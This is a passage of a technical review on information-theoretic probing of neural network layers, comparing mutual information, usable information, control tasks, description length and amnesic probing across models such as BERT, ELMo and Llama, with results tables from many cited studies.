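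The same problem arises with language models, and it bears directly on the claim about part of speech. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information. They prove that BERT's output vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence itself.

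The proof assumes that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words in context. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact coincidence is extremely unlikely. (They set aside the rounding of numbers in real computers.) One can then, in principle, recover the sentence from its vectors. Let S be the sentence and R the sequence of vectors. R is a function of S, so I(R;Y) ≤ I(S;Y). S is also a function of R, so I(S;Y) ≤ I(R;Y), and the two must be equal. If the assumption holds at every layer, then every layer has the same mutual information with Y. They call looking for syntax in BERT's vectors "nonsensical" under this definition of probing, because the answer is known before any experiment.

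They ran experiments all the same, to find out how much more a probe could get from BERT than from the identity of the word alone. They call this difference the gain:

gain = I(R;Y) − I(c(R);Y) = H(Y|c(R)) − H(Y|R)

Here R is BERT's vector for one word, and c is a control function that removes the influence of the sentence. Their main control replaced R with the word's fastText vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs. They tested multilingual BERT on eleven languages, from English to Telugu. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks as probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. Its cross-entropy on test data, in bits, was their estimate of the remaining uncertainty.

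| Property and language | Entropy | Left after fastText | Left after BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 bits | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 bits | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 (8.8%) |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 bits | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 (−4.2%) |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 bits | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 bits | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 (1.2%) |

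For part of speech, BERT beat the control in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9% of the property's entropy. Most words have a usual part of speech, so the word alone is enough to identify it in most cases. Dependency labels describe the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object, and vary more with the sentence. BERT beat the control on these labels in every language, but the largest gain, in English, was about 12%.

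The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vector determines the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimate for Turkish to the finite training data, from which the probe could not learn to recover everything in BERT's vector. Another of their controls shows the same problem. It represents each word only by its identity, which is enough to look up the word's fastText vector, so it must be at least as informative as that vector. Yet in English it left 0.64 bits of uncertainty about part of speech, compared with 0.39 for fastText. These estimates therefore depend on how easily a probe can learn from a vector as well as on how much information the vector contains.

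With perfect probes, the gain would equal the information that the rest of the sentence adds to the word. This amount is a property of the language, such as English or Turkish, and would be the same for any model that gives different sentences different representations. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend defining and measuring how easy information is to extract, instead of how much there is.

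### Recovering the prompt from the activations

The assumption of unique vectors has since received a proof for a large class of language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, study decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current chatbots, in which each word or word fragment (token) can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. They prove that two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. The argument has four steps:

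1. Take any two prompts and consider the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights. The components of a transformer are smooth enough to make this function real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume.
3. It is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts. For example, one attention head (the component that moves information between tokens) can copy the first token on which they differ to the last position.
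4. Random starting weights therefore avoid a collision with probability one. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it cannot flatten it onto a set of zero volume, so training preserves the result.

The proof does not cover two tokens with identical input vectors, which would be indistinguishable. It also assumes smooth activation functions and no rounding, and it does not cover BERT, in which tokens draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones.

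Nikolaou and colleagues also tested real models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last, far above their collision threshold of one millionth. Models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits had no collisions either.

They also reconstructed prompts from activations. Their algorithm starts with the first token, tries candidates from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed vector, and then moves on to the next token. Given the vectors at every position in one layer, it recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small without error. They conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". For any property that depends only on the text, all layers of such a model have exactly the same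 mutual information with that property in theory, and very nearly the same in practice.

However, the reconstruction requires a copy of the model and a search through its vocabulary. The result does not imply that a later layer or a simple probe could use differences as small as 0.001.

### One position is not a whole layer

The data-processing inequality applies to the whole layer state, but many studies measure something smaller, such as the vector at one word's position. That vector depends on more than the previous layer's vector at the same position, because attention also brings in information from other positions, so it can gain information with depth.

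Pimentel and colleagues give the example of "love", a noun in "love is blind" and often a verb elsewhere. Suppose it is a noun half the time and a verb half the time, and the preceding word always determines which. Before any attention, the vector for "love" depends only on the word and perhaps its position. If position doesn't help predict the part of speech, this vector carries 0 bits of information about it. After an attention head copies in the preceding word, the vector carries 1 bit. The whole layer state carries 1 bit at both depths, because it already contained the preceding word. The vector at one position can never carry more information about the part of speech than the whole state of its own layer or any earlier layer.

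This gives researchers who score single positions a reason to expect a rise, though perhaps not the gradual one they often report. Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts that shared a last-token vector, even in the first layer. If the first-layer vector identifies the entire prompt, its mutual information with any property of the prompt is already at its maximum, and a score that keeps climbing until layer 12 must be measuring something else.

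In other models, a single vector leaves out much more. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, studied DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that represents an image with one vector per patch and an additional summary vector. They used images of 18 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of eight shapes, and measured the information about which combinations were present. The entropy of this variable was 39.9 bits. Their best probe on the final layer's summary vector extracted 19.4 bits (48.5%), while another probe extracted 36.8 bits (92.2%) from the full set of patch vectors in the same layer. Probes identified the colours and shapes present about equally well from either source, so the summary vector mainly lacked information about which colour went with which shape. These figures are lower limits on the information present, and the two probes had different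 designs, but the gap of about 17 bits suggests that a single vector's score should not be treated as the whole layer's.

Projections (weighted sums of a layer's activations) escape the inequality too, just as single neurons do.

### Choosing a layer for a robot

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by passing activations from a pretrained vision-language model (the backbone) to a smaller network that chooses movements (the action head). The designer must choose which backbone layer the action head reads. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Layer Mystery of VLA* that, by the data-processing inequality, no layer can have more information about the correct action than the layers before it. If the amount of information determined which layer was best, the first layer would always be at least as good as any other.

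They tested this by training a separate action head on every layer of three frozen backbones, with three runs each, on two sets of simulated tasks called LIBERO and CALVIN.

| Backbone | Tasks | Best layer | Success at best layer | Success at deepest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-2B (28 layers) | LIBERO | 15 | 76.3% | 62.9% |
| Qwen-2B (28 layers) | LIBERO | 3 | 76.8% | 55.6% |
| Abot-4B (36 layers) | LIBERO | 31 | 98.4% | 96.6% |
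| Cosmos-2B | CALVIN | 11 | 64.4% | 39.6% |
| Qwen-2B | CALVIN | 16 | 64.7% | 36.0% |
| Abot-4B | CALVIN | 12 | 66.1% | 48.8% |

The best layer was never the first or the last, and it changed with the tasks. In Qwen-2B it was layer 3 for one set of tasks and layer 16 for the other, with the same backbone weights. Layers therefore differ in how useful they are to an action head, but mutual information cannot explain why usefulness peaks at an intermediate layer.

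Liu and colleagues also looked for a cheaper way to find the best layer. The most reliable was InfoNCE, a common estimator of mutual information. It trains a small network to pick, from a batch of N inputs, the one that belongs to a given action, using only the activations of one layer. The better it does, the higher the estimate, which is a lower bound on the true information. If the bound were tight, the estimate could not increase with depth. In fact it rose and fell along with the robot's success rate, with rank correlations across layers between 0.36 and 0.94. Choosing the layer with the highest estimate cost 3.7 percentage points of success on average compared with the best layer, while always choosing the deepest cost 17.9. (Always reading layer 16 would have cost 3.3, but nobody could have known this without training all the action heads.)

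The estimate was thus useful because it failed to track mutual information. Liu and colleagues suggest that the estimator and the action head have the same imperfections in training. They offer an explanation based on the information bottleneck, in which a good layer keeps information about the action and drops irrelevant details of the input. This could produce a peak in the middle layers if the backbone discards those details along the way. But if its layers are nearly one-to-one, as those of text-only transformers seem to be, the amounts of information about the action and about the input barely change with depth, and the explanation fails. They acknowledge that the cause may lie outside information theory.

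The same difficulty arises when an action head reads several layers at once. Liu and colleagues prove that a set of layers holds exactly as much information as its shallowest member, since the others are functions of it. Combining layers did worse than the best single layer in 47 of 54 configurations. But in 28 of the 54, it did better than the shallowest layer in the set, even though the other layers added no information. Liu and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers may have made the information easier for the action head to decode.

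## The case for measuring what a given decoder can extract

Deeper layers sometimes helped a robot's action head, which is surprising only if the amount of information is what matters. Many researchers argue that computation can make information easier to use, and that mutual information does not measure this.

*Conditional probing* gives the example of an encrypted document and its plain text. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the encryption. A reader without the key can learn the topic only from the plain text. Similarly, BERT may make the information in a sentence easier to extract without adding any. Pimentel and colleagues doubted that probing makes sense, but *Conditional probing* concludes that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing.

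### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what a decoder can do. They start with a predictive family V, which is a set of functions such as all linear classifiers. Each function f takes a layer state t and returns a probability for every value of the target. It can also work with no input, written ∅. The V-entropy is the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any member of the family can reach or approach:

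H_V(Y|T) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[t](y)]

Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in V-entropy that comes from seeing the layer:

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|T)

Xu and colleagues add the condition that a decoder may always ignore its input, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear functions that predict a number with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information equals the variance that a linear regression explains. Unlike mutual information, usable information can depend on which variable is used to predict the other. For example, it is easy to compute an encrypted message from its plain text but hard to recover the plain text from it.

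The two-bit network shows how usable information can rise with depth. Here V is the set of linear decoders, which compute a total w₁A + w₂B + b and turn it into a probability that the target is 1, with higher totals giving higher probabilities. For layer 1, the decoder would need low totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and high totals for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but both pairs have the same average total, whatever the weights. The best decoder sets the weights to zero and gives every input a probability of one half. This leaves the full bit of uncertainty, so layer 1 has 0 bits of usable information. Layer 2 holds the answer in one unit, and the remaining uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the decoder's weight on that unit grows, so layer 2 has 1 bit.

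(Accuracy would give a different impression of layer 1. A linear rule that answers 1 unless both bits are 0 is right for three inputs out of four. In bits, its confident mistake on the fourth costs more than the three correct answers save.)

A decoder with a hidden layer of two ReLU units can get the full bit from layer 1. One unit computes max(0, A − B), the other computes max(0, B − A), and their sum is A XOR B. The ranking of the layers can also reverse. If layer 2 is noisy and holds the wrong value one time in ten, its information about the target falls to 0.53 bits, which is less than this decoder gets from layer 1.

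| Decoder | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Noisy layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Two hidden ReLU units | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Any function | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

With the noisy layer, a researcher who uses linear probes would place the variable in layer 2, one who uses the larger probe would place it in layer 1, and each would be right about their own decoder. More generally, usable information can rise from one layer to the next only if the decoder family cannot compute the step between them. A family that can compute layer 2 from layer 1 and then decode the result will always do at least as well on layer 1 as on layer 2.

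Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that shrinks with more data and grows with the complexity of the decoder family. But V-information describes the best decoder in the family, no matter how much data it would take to find that decoder. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) account for limited data in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* by defining the information that a learner with particular starting beliefs can extract after seeing a given set of examples.

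This quantity can be negative. For example, a learner might believe, before seeing any data, that two independent fair coins match with probability 2/3. Without seeing the first coin, the learner gives each side of the second a probability of 1/2, for a log loss of 1 bit. After seeing it, the average log loss rises to ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 1.085 bits, so the first coin has given the learner about −0.085 bits of information. Similarly, Pimentel and Cotterell found that high-dimensional representations such as BERT's could make predictions worse when examples were very scarce. With more data, their measure approaches V-information for the learner's family of decoders. The measure was Pimentel's own answer to the earlier call for a way to quantify how easy information is to extract.

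### Conditional probing

Even with a fixed family of decoders, a layer's score mixes what the network worked out from the sentence with what was obvious from the word. Researchers often deal with this by subtracting the score of a baseline, such as the word's vector in the input layer. *Conditional probing* points out a flaw in this method. A layer that held only the aspects of part of speech that depend on the sentence could score below the baseline, because most words are not ambiguous. Its proposed alternative has four steps:

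1. Choose a baseline B, for example the input-layer vector of the word.
2. Train a probe on B joined to a vector of zeros, which stands in for the missing layer.
3. Train another probe, from the same family, on B joined to the layer's vector T.
4. Subtract the remaining uncertainty of the probe in step 3 from that of the probe in step 2.

The result estimates conditional usable information:

I_V(T→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,T)

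Suppose a target has 2 bits of entropy, one determined by the word and the other by the sentence. A probe can extract both bits from layer 1 but only the sentence's bit from layer 2. Subtracting the word-only baseline's 1 bit gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit for layer 1 and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for layer 2. Conditioning on the baseline instead gives each layer 1 bit, because both layers provide the sentence's bit, which the baseline lacks.

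*Conditional probing* used linear probes to apply both methods to ELMo, an older language model with an input layer of word vectors and two recurrent layers above it.

| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 | Subtraction: layer 2 | Conditioning: layer 1 | Conditioning: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
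| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, conditioning halves the gap between the layers, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so much of layer 1's apparent advantage came from information already available in the word vector. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers when measured by subtraction, but conditioning showed that the information absent from the input layer stays accessible much deeper into the network. Conditioning also shrank the differences between layers for dependency labels, but it did not change the results for named entities and sentiment.

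The main text gives no error bars for either model and no results from repeated training of the probes. From rounding alone, the remaining gap in ELMo could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03 bits. The evidence that conditioning narrows the gap is therefore stronger than the evidence that layer 1 is still ahead.

### How powerful a probe should be

Researchers disagree about which family of probes to use. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a powerful probe might learn a task with little help from the representation. To measure this, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same one in every sentence. A probe can do well on this control task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

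On ELMo's layer 1, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of real tags and 71.2% of random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

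Selectivity also changed the ranking of layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that probes use it as a shortcut to part of speech. They left open which layer represents part of speech better. Conditional probing addresses this question by giving the word vector to both probes. Layer 1's advantage then shrank but did not reverse, so the selectivity result seems to reflect how easy the words are to memorise more than which layer makes part of speech easiest to extract.

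Pimentel and colleagues argue against limiting the complexity of probes. A probe's remaining uncertainty about a variable is never lower than the true conditional entropy, so the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate of mutual information. They see no difference between learning a task from a representation and finding that the representation encodes it. They also criticise the control task because it gives each word only one label. "Love", for example, must always be a noun or always a verb, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

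If the aim is to estimate mutual information, the argument for using the best probe is correct. But that approach cannot help locate a variable, because the paper that makes the argument also proves a theorem about BERT which implies that there is nothing to find. A restricted probe makes sense for measuring what a simple decoder could extract from a layer, but the choice of restriction then needs a reason. *Conditional probing* treats the probe family as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property, and researchers should choose that family for reasons outside the experiment.

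A further weakness of control tasks is that a probe's accuracy on random tags may depend on the representation as well as the probe's own ability. The tags depend on the word, and a representation can make the word easier or harder to recognise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after testing a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, the probe was the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

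Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That is too strong given the results for ELMo, but control tasks can rule out a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes outperformed this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

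### Counting the cost of the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, wanted to avoid choosing a probe's size by hand. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations of a set of words, but only Alice has the tags, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct tag a probability p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits, so a tag with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. Bob also needs the probe, so the bits needed to describe it count towards the total. This total is the description length, and a shorter one means that the tags are easier to extract from the representations.

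One way to compute it is the variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the tags. Weights that need little precision cost little to send. The alternative is the online code, which avoids sending the weights:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags with a code that treats all tags as equally likely.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the tags sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block, which brings the total to 0.2%.
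4. They retrain and repeat, with blocks that roughly double in size, until Bob has all the tags.

The online code is shorter when a probe learns quickly from the representation. For part of speech in ELMo, both codes were shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2, and much longer for random tags than for real ones. On the input layer, the random tags took 267 kilobits to send and the real ones 163. The probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), so accuracy alone would have suggested that they were easier.

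Description length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. The probe was more accurate on layer 1 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) but on layer 2 with another (97.48% against 97.38%). The description lengths of the two layers were clearly different across five seeds.

The table lists the part-of-speech results for ELMo. *Conditional probing* used a different corpus from the other two studies.

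| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Accuracy, probe with 1,000 hidden units (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.3% | 97.0% | 1 |
| Selectivity, linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Selectivity, probe with 1,000 hidden units | 4.5 | 8.8 | 2 |
| Usable information, baseline subtracted | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits | 1 |
| Usable information, conditional on baseline | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | 1 |
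| Description length, variational code | 85 kilobits | 103 kilobits | 1 |
| Description length, online code | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | 1 |

Layer 1 scores better than layer 2 on most of the measures, and the exception is the one that gives a layer a worse score for making words easy to identify. For other properties, the better layer is less clear. Voita and Titov tested seven in a further experiment and wrote that layer 2 was worse than layer 1 on all of them. Their variational code lengths support this, but the online code was slightly shorter for layer 2 on named entities (26 kilobits against 27) and on relations between words (8.6 against 8.8). Accuracy was also higher for layer 2 on both. These gaps are small, but they show that the best layer can depend on how a measure accounts for the probe's complexity.

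### The ordering of BERT's layers

The best-known claim about layers came from probes and predates most of these refinements. Tenney and colleagues reported that BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing system, from parts of speech to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). For each property, they used their two measures to calculate an average layer number. The "centre of gravity" weights each layer number by the weight the probe learned to give that layer, and the "expected layer" weights it by the improvement from adding that layer. For instance, if adding layers 1, 2 and 3 improves the score by 6, 3 and 1 points, the expected layer is (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1)/10 = 1.5.

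They described the work as exploratory and found exceptions to the order within single sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. At later layers, once the probes had identified it as the thing being "smoked", they relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team.

Later studies weakened the claim in several ways:

- De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, studied a Dutch version of BERT and the multilingual one. Even for part of speech alone, they found information spread over different layers, and suggest combining layers instead of picking the best.
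- Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, showed that the learned weights can mislead because activations are larger in some layers than in others. If one layer's activations are ten times as large, it contributes ten times as much at the same weight. Using description length instead, they found that linguistic knowledge was concentrated in the deeper layers of ELECTRA and the earlier layers of XLNet, two models related to BERT.
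- Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested how well the two averages matched the traditional order across the eight properties. The expected layer matched it closely (a correlation of 0.933), but the centre of gravity did not (0.319, p = 0.44).

Niu and colleagues also doubt that the expected layer means much. For all eight properties, the largest improvement came within the first four of 24 layers, and for six of them it came at layer 1. The expected layers therefore differ mainly because some properties have a longer tail of small improvements in later layers. They argue that the data fit an alternative equally well, in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through the whole network, with semantic information spread more evenly.

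They also point out that adding a layer sometimes lowered the score, although each probe in the series had access to one more layer than the last. Usable information cannot fall when a layer is added if the decoder can ignore that layer. Tenney and colleagues attribute the drops to overfitting, which means that the scores also reflect how well each probe trained.

Some evidence for layer-by-layer differences does not depend on probes. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge*, examined BERT's predictions of missing words at each layer and found similar localisation. But the layers at which syntactic and semantic information appeared depended on the word's category. The evidence therefore shows that BERT's layers differ, but it does not support a single order for whole kinds of linguistic knowledge.

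### Comparing layers with more than one decoder

If a score depends on the decoder, researchers can check a claim about layers by changing the decoder. Li and Subramani (*Model Internal Sleuthing*, 2025) did this with 25 language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1. They trained probes to identify a word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense).

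For lemmas, the accuracy of linear probes fell with depth in every model, from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa. Probes with a hidden layer of 64 units were more accurate and declined less. Both kinds of probe did best in the early layers, but the probes with a hidden layer could still extract much of what the linear probes missed in the later layers. For inflection, both kinds scored between 0.9 and 1.0 at almost every layer. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, scored lower and declined with depth. A researcher who had used only random forests might have concluded that information about inflection fades in the later layers.

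The decoder can make an even larger difference. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied six models that predict a missing column in a table of data. They stopped each model after a given layer and passed the activations to a decoder. With the model's original decoder, which is built for the final layer's format, predictions became good only at later layers. When they trained a separate decoder for each layer, performance was already high in the early layers. The original decoder shows when the activations reach the format that the model's output stage can use, and the trained decoders show when the answer can be extracted by a decoder fitted to each layer. The layer where a prediction forms could mean either one.

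Whether two layers count as alike also depends on the decoder. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define two representations as equivalent for a task if neither adds usable information once the decoder has the other. They show that two representations can differ for a restricted family of decoders but be equivalent for a more flexible one. In the two-bit network, layer 2 adds one bit of usable information to layer 1 for a linear decoder, but none for a decoder with two hidden ReLU units.

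Some comparisons depend less on the choice of decoder. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a decoder could reconstruct a layer's input from its output in image classifiers. They describe their scores as relative to the decoder, in the sense of V-information, and as lower bounds, because wider decoders recovered more from layers that compress their input. They also compared trained layers with random ones. The sign of the difference was the same for a linear decoder as for the widest one in 18 of the 20 layers they checked.

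## The case that a variable is represented only if the network uses it

The researcher adds the decoder, and the network itself may never perform the same computation. Many neuroscientists and interpretability researchers therefore hold that a layer represents a variable only if later stages use the information. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen note that neuroscientists sometimes infer an "explicit" representation from successful linear decoding, tacitly assuming that downstream neurons also read the information. Experimenters can test this assumption by manipulating the activity and observing the effect on behaviour.

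Suppose layer 2 of the two-bit network had a second unit that copied A, and no later layer used it. A probe could decode A perfectly from layer 2, and the layer would carry 1 bit of information about A, but changing the unit would never affect the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar network to argue that probes cannot measure causal properties.

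### Properties that the task does not need

Trained networks also contain unneeded information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks on only those pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which made up 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help with the task. They trained other networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both groups of networks for the tense of new sentences. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

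In one type of network, probes identified tense almost as accurately when it was useless in training (82.8%) as when it varied (82.9%), compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy was also similar in the two cases for the subject's number (78.8% and 79.5%) and the object's number (75.5% and 76.1%).

Much of this information came from the initial word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on the full dataset but started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A layer can therefore score high because the information was already in the input.

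In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. Probes still identified the strings containing a c well above chance, though less accurately in networks with fewer units. This shows that networks can retain information that does not help with the task they were trained on, but not how often the information found by probes is of this kind.

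### Amnesic probing

A more direct test is to remove a property from a network and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the smaller version of BERT:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the directions in the activations that the classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until the classifiers do no better than always guessing the most common label (within one percentage point).
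4. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the network and measure how well it predicts words.

Deleting any direction can do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows the results for BERT's final activations, which have 768 dimensions. BERT received the complete sentence as input and predicted 94% of the words correctly before any deletion.

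| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction after random deletion | Word prediction after deleting the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
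| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Part of speech clearly matters to the predictions. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the 12 tags again and retrained the output stage, accuracy recovered to 97%, which suggests that losing the tags was enough to explain the drop. Probes could also find phrase boundaries, but deleting this information slightly improved word prediction. The evidence that dependency labels matter is weak, because random deletion reduced accuracy almost as much as deleting the labels did.

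Probe accuracy did not predict how much a property mattered (the rank correlation was about 0.09). But six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, and removing some properties meant removing many more directions than removing others.

Elazar and colleagues also deleted the 12-tag version of part of speech from one layer at a time. The layer where this did the most damage depended on the input:

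- When the word to be predicted was hidden, as in BERT's training, the damage was greatest around layer 3 and at layer 12. Probes could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers.
- When the word was visible, the damage peaked at layer 11, with a loss of about 41 points, although probes scored above 80% at every layer. Tenney and colleagues, who also used visible words, had placed part of speech in the earliest layers of the larger BERT.

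However, these results only partly show where the network uses part of speech, because the method deletes only what linear classifiers can find, and later layers can reconstruct the property from what remains. When the words were visible, deleting part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for a deeper layer. A small effect in an early layer may therefore mean that the network recovered the information, and a large effect near the end may partly reflect how few layers were left to recover it.

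### A neuron's information and its importance

A similar test applies to comparisons of layers that are based on single neurons. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) examines whether the neurons with the most information about an image's class are the ones that matter for classifying it. The study trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, and networks with four hidden layers on small colour photographs. Results were averaged over 50 runs per setting, or 35 for the photographs.

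One study reduced each neuron's output to two values and computed its mutual information with the class. For digits and clothing, neurons in the deeper layer carried more information about the class, as in VGG-16. The trend was less clear for photographs.

They then switched off neurons in the digit networks, starting with the least informative in either layer. This did more harm than switching off neurons at random, though it should have done less if information indicated importance. The difference was mild in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and severe in those trained with dropout.

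The least informative neurons were mostly in layer 1, and layer 2 depended on their output to classify the input. When Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons within each layer, the more informative ones generally did matter more. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two neurons in layer 1 carry 0.1 and 0.2 bits, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points respectively. Two neurons in layer 2 carry 0.5 and 0.6 bits, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more informative neuron in each layer matters more, but the two most informative neurons overall matter least.

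Amjad and colleagues attribute the small effect of removing deeper neurons to redundancy. In the fourth hidden layer of the photograph networks, 100 neurons were enough for full accuracy, but about 250 had to be removed to destroy the network's ability to classify. They conclude that it is "ill-advised" to compare such information values across layers. Even within a layer, the link between information and importance was weak in networks with sigmoid activation functions (which squeeze values between 0 and 1).

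Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, build the intervention into the information measure. They force all the units of a layer into random states, with every state equally likely, and measure the mutual information between that layer and the next:

EI = I(L₁;L₂) | do(L₁ = H^max)

Here L₁ and L₂ are the two layers, and the "do" expression stands for the randomisation. With layer 1 randomised, any information the layers share must come from the first layer's influence on the second. This shared information is called effective information. In the two-bit network, randomising layer 1 gives it 2 bits of entropy, of which 1 bit reaches layer 2. For a single connection to a sigmoid unit, effective information peaks at a weight of about 2.7 and then declines, because larger weights push the unit's output to its extremes.

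Effective information measures how strongly one layer affects the next, but it involves no target variable, so it can't show whether a layer uses part of speech. It also depends on random states that the network might never enter by itself. Estimating it takes many samples, and Mattsson and colleagues used ten million for networks whose widest layer had 25 units.

### Interchange interventions

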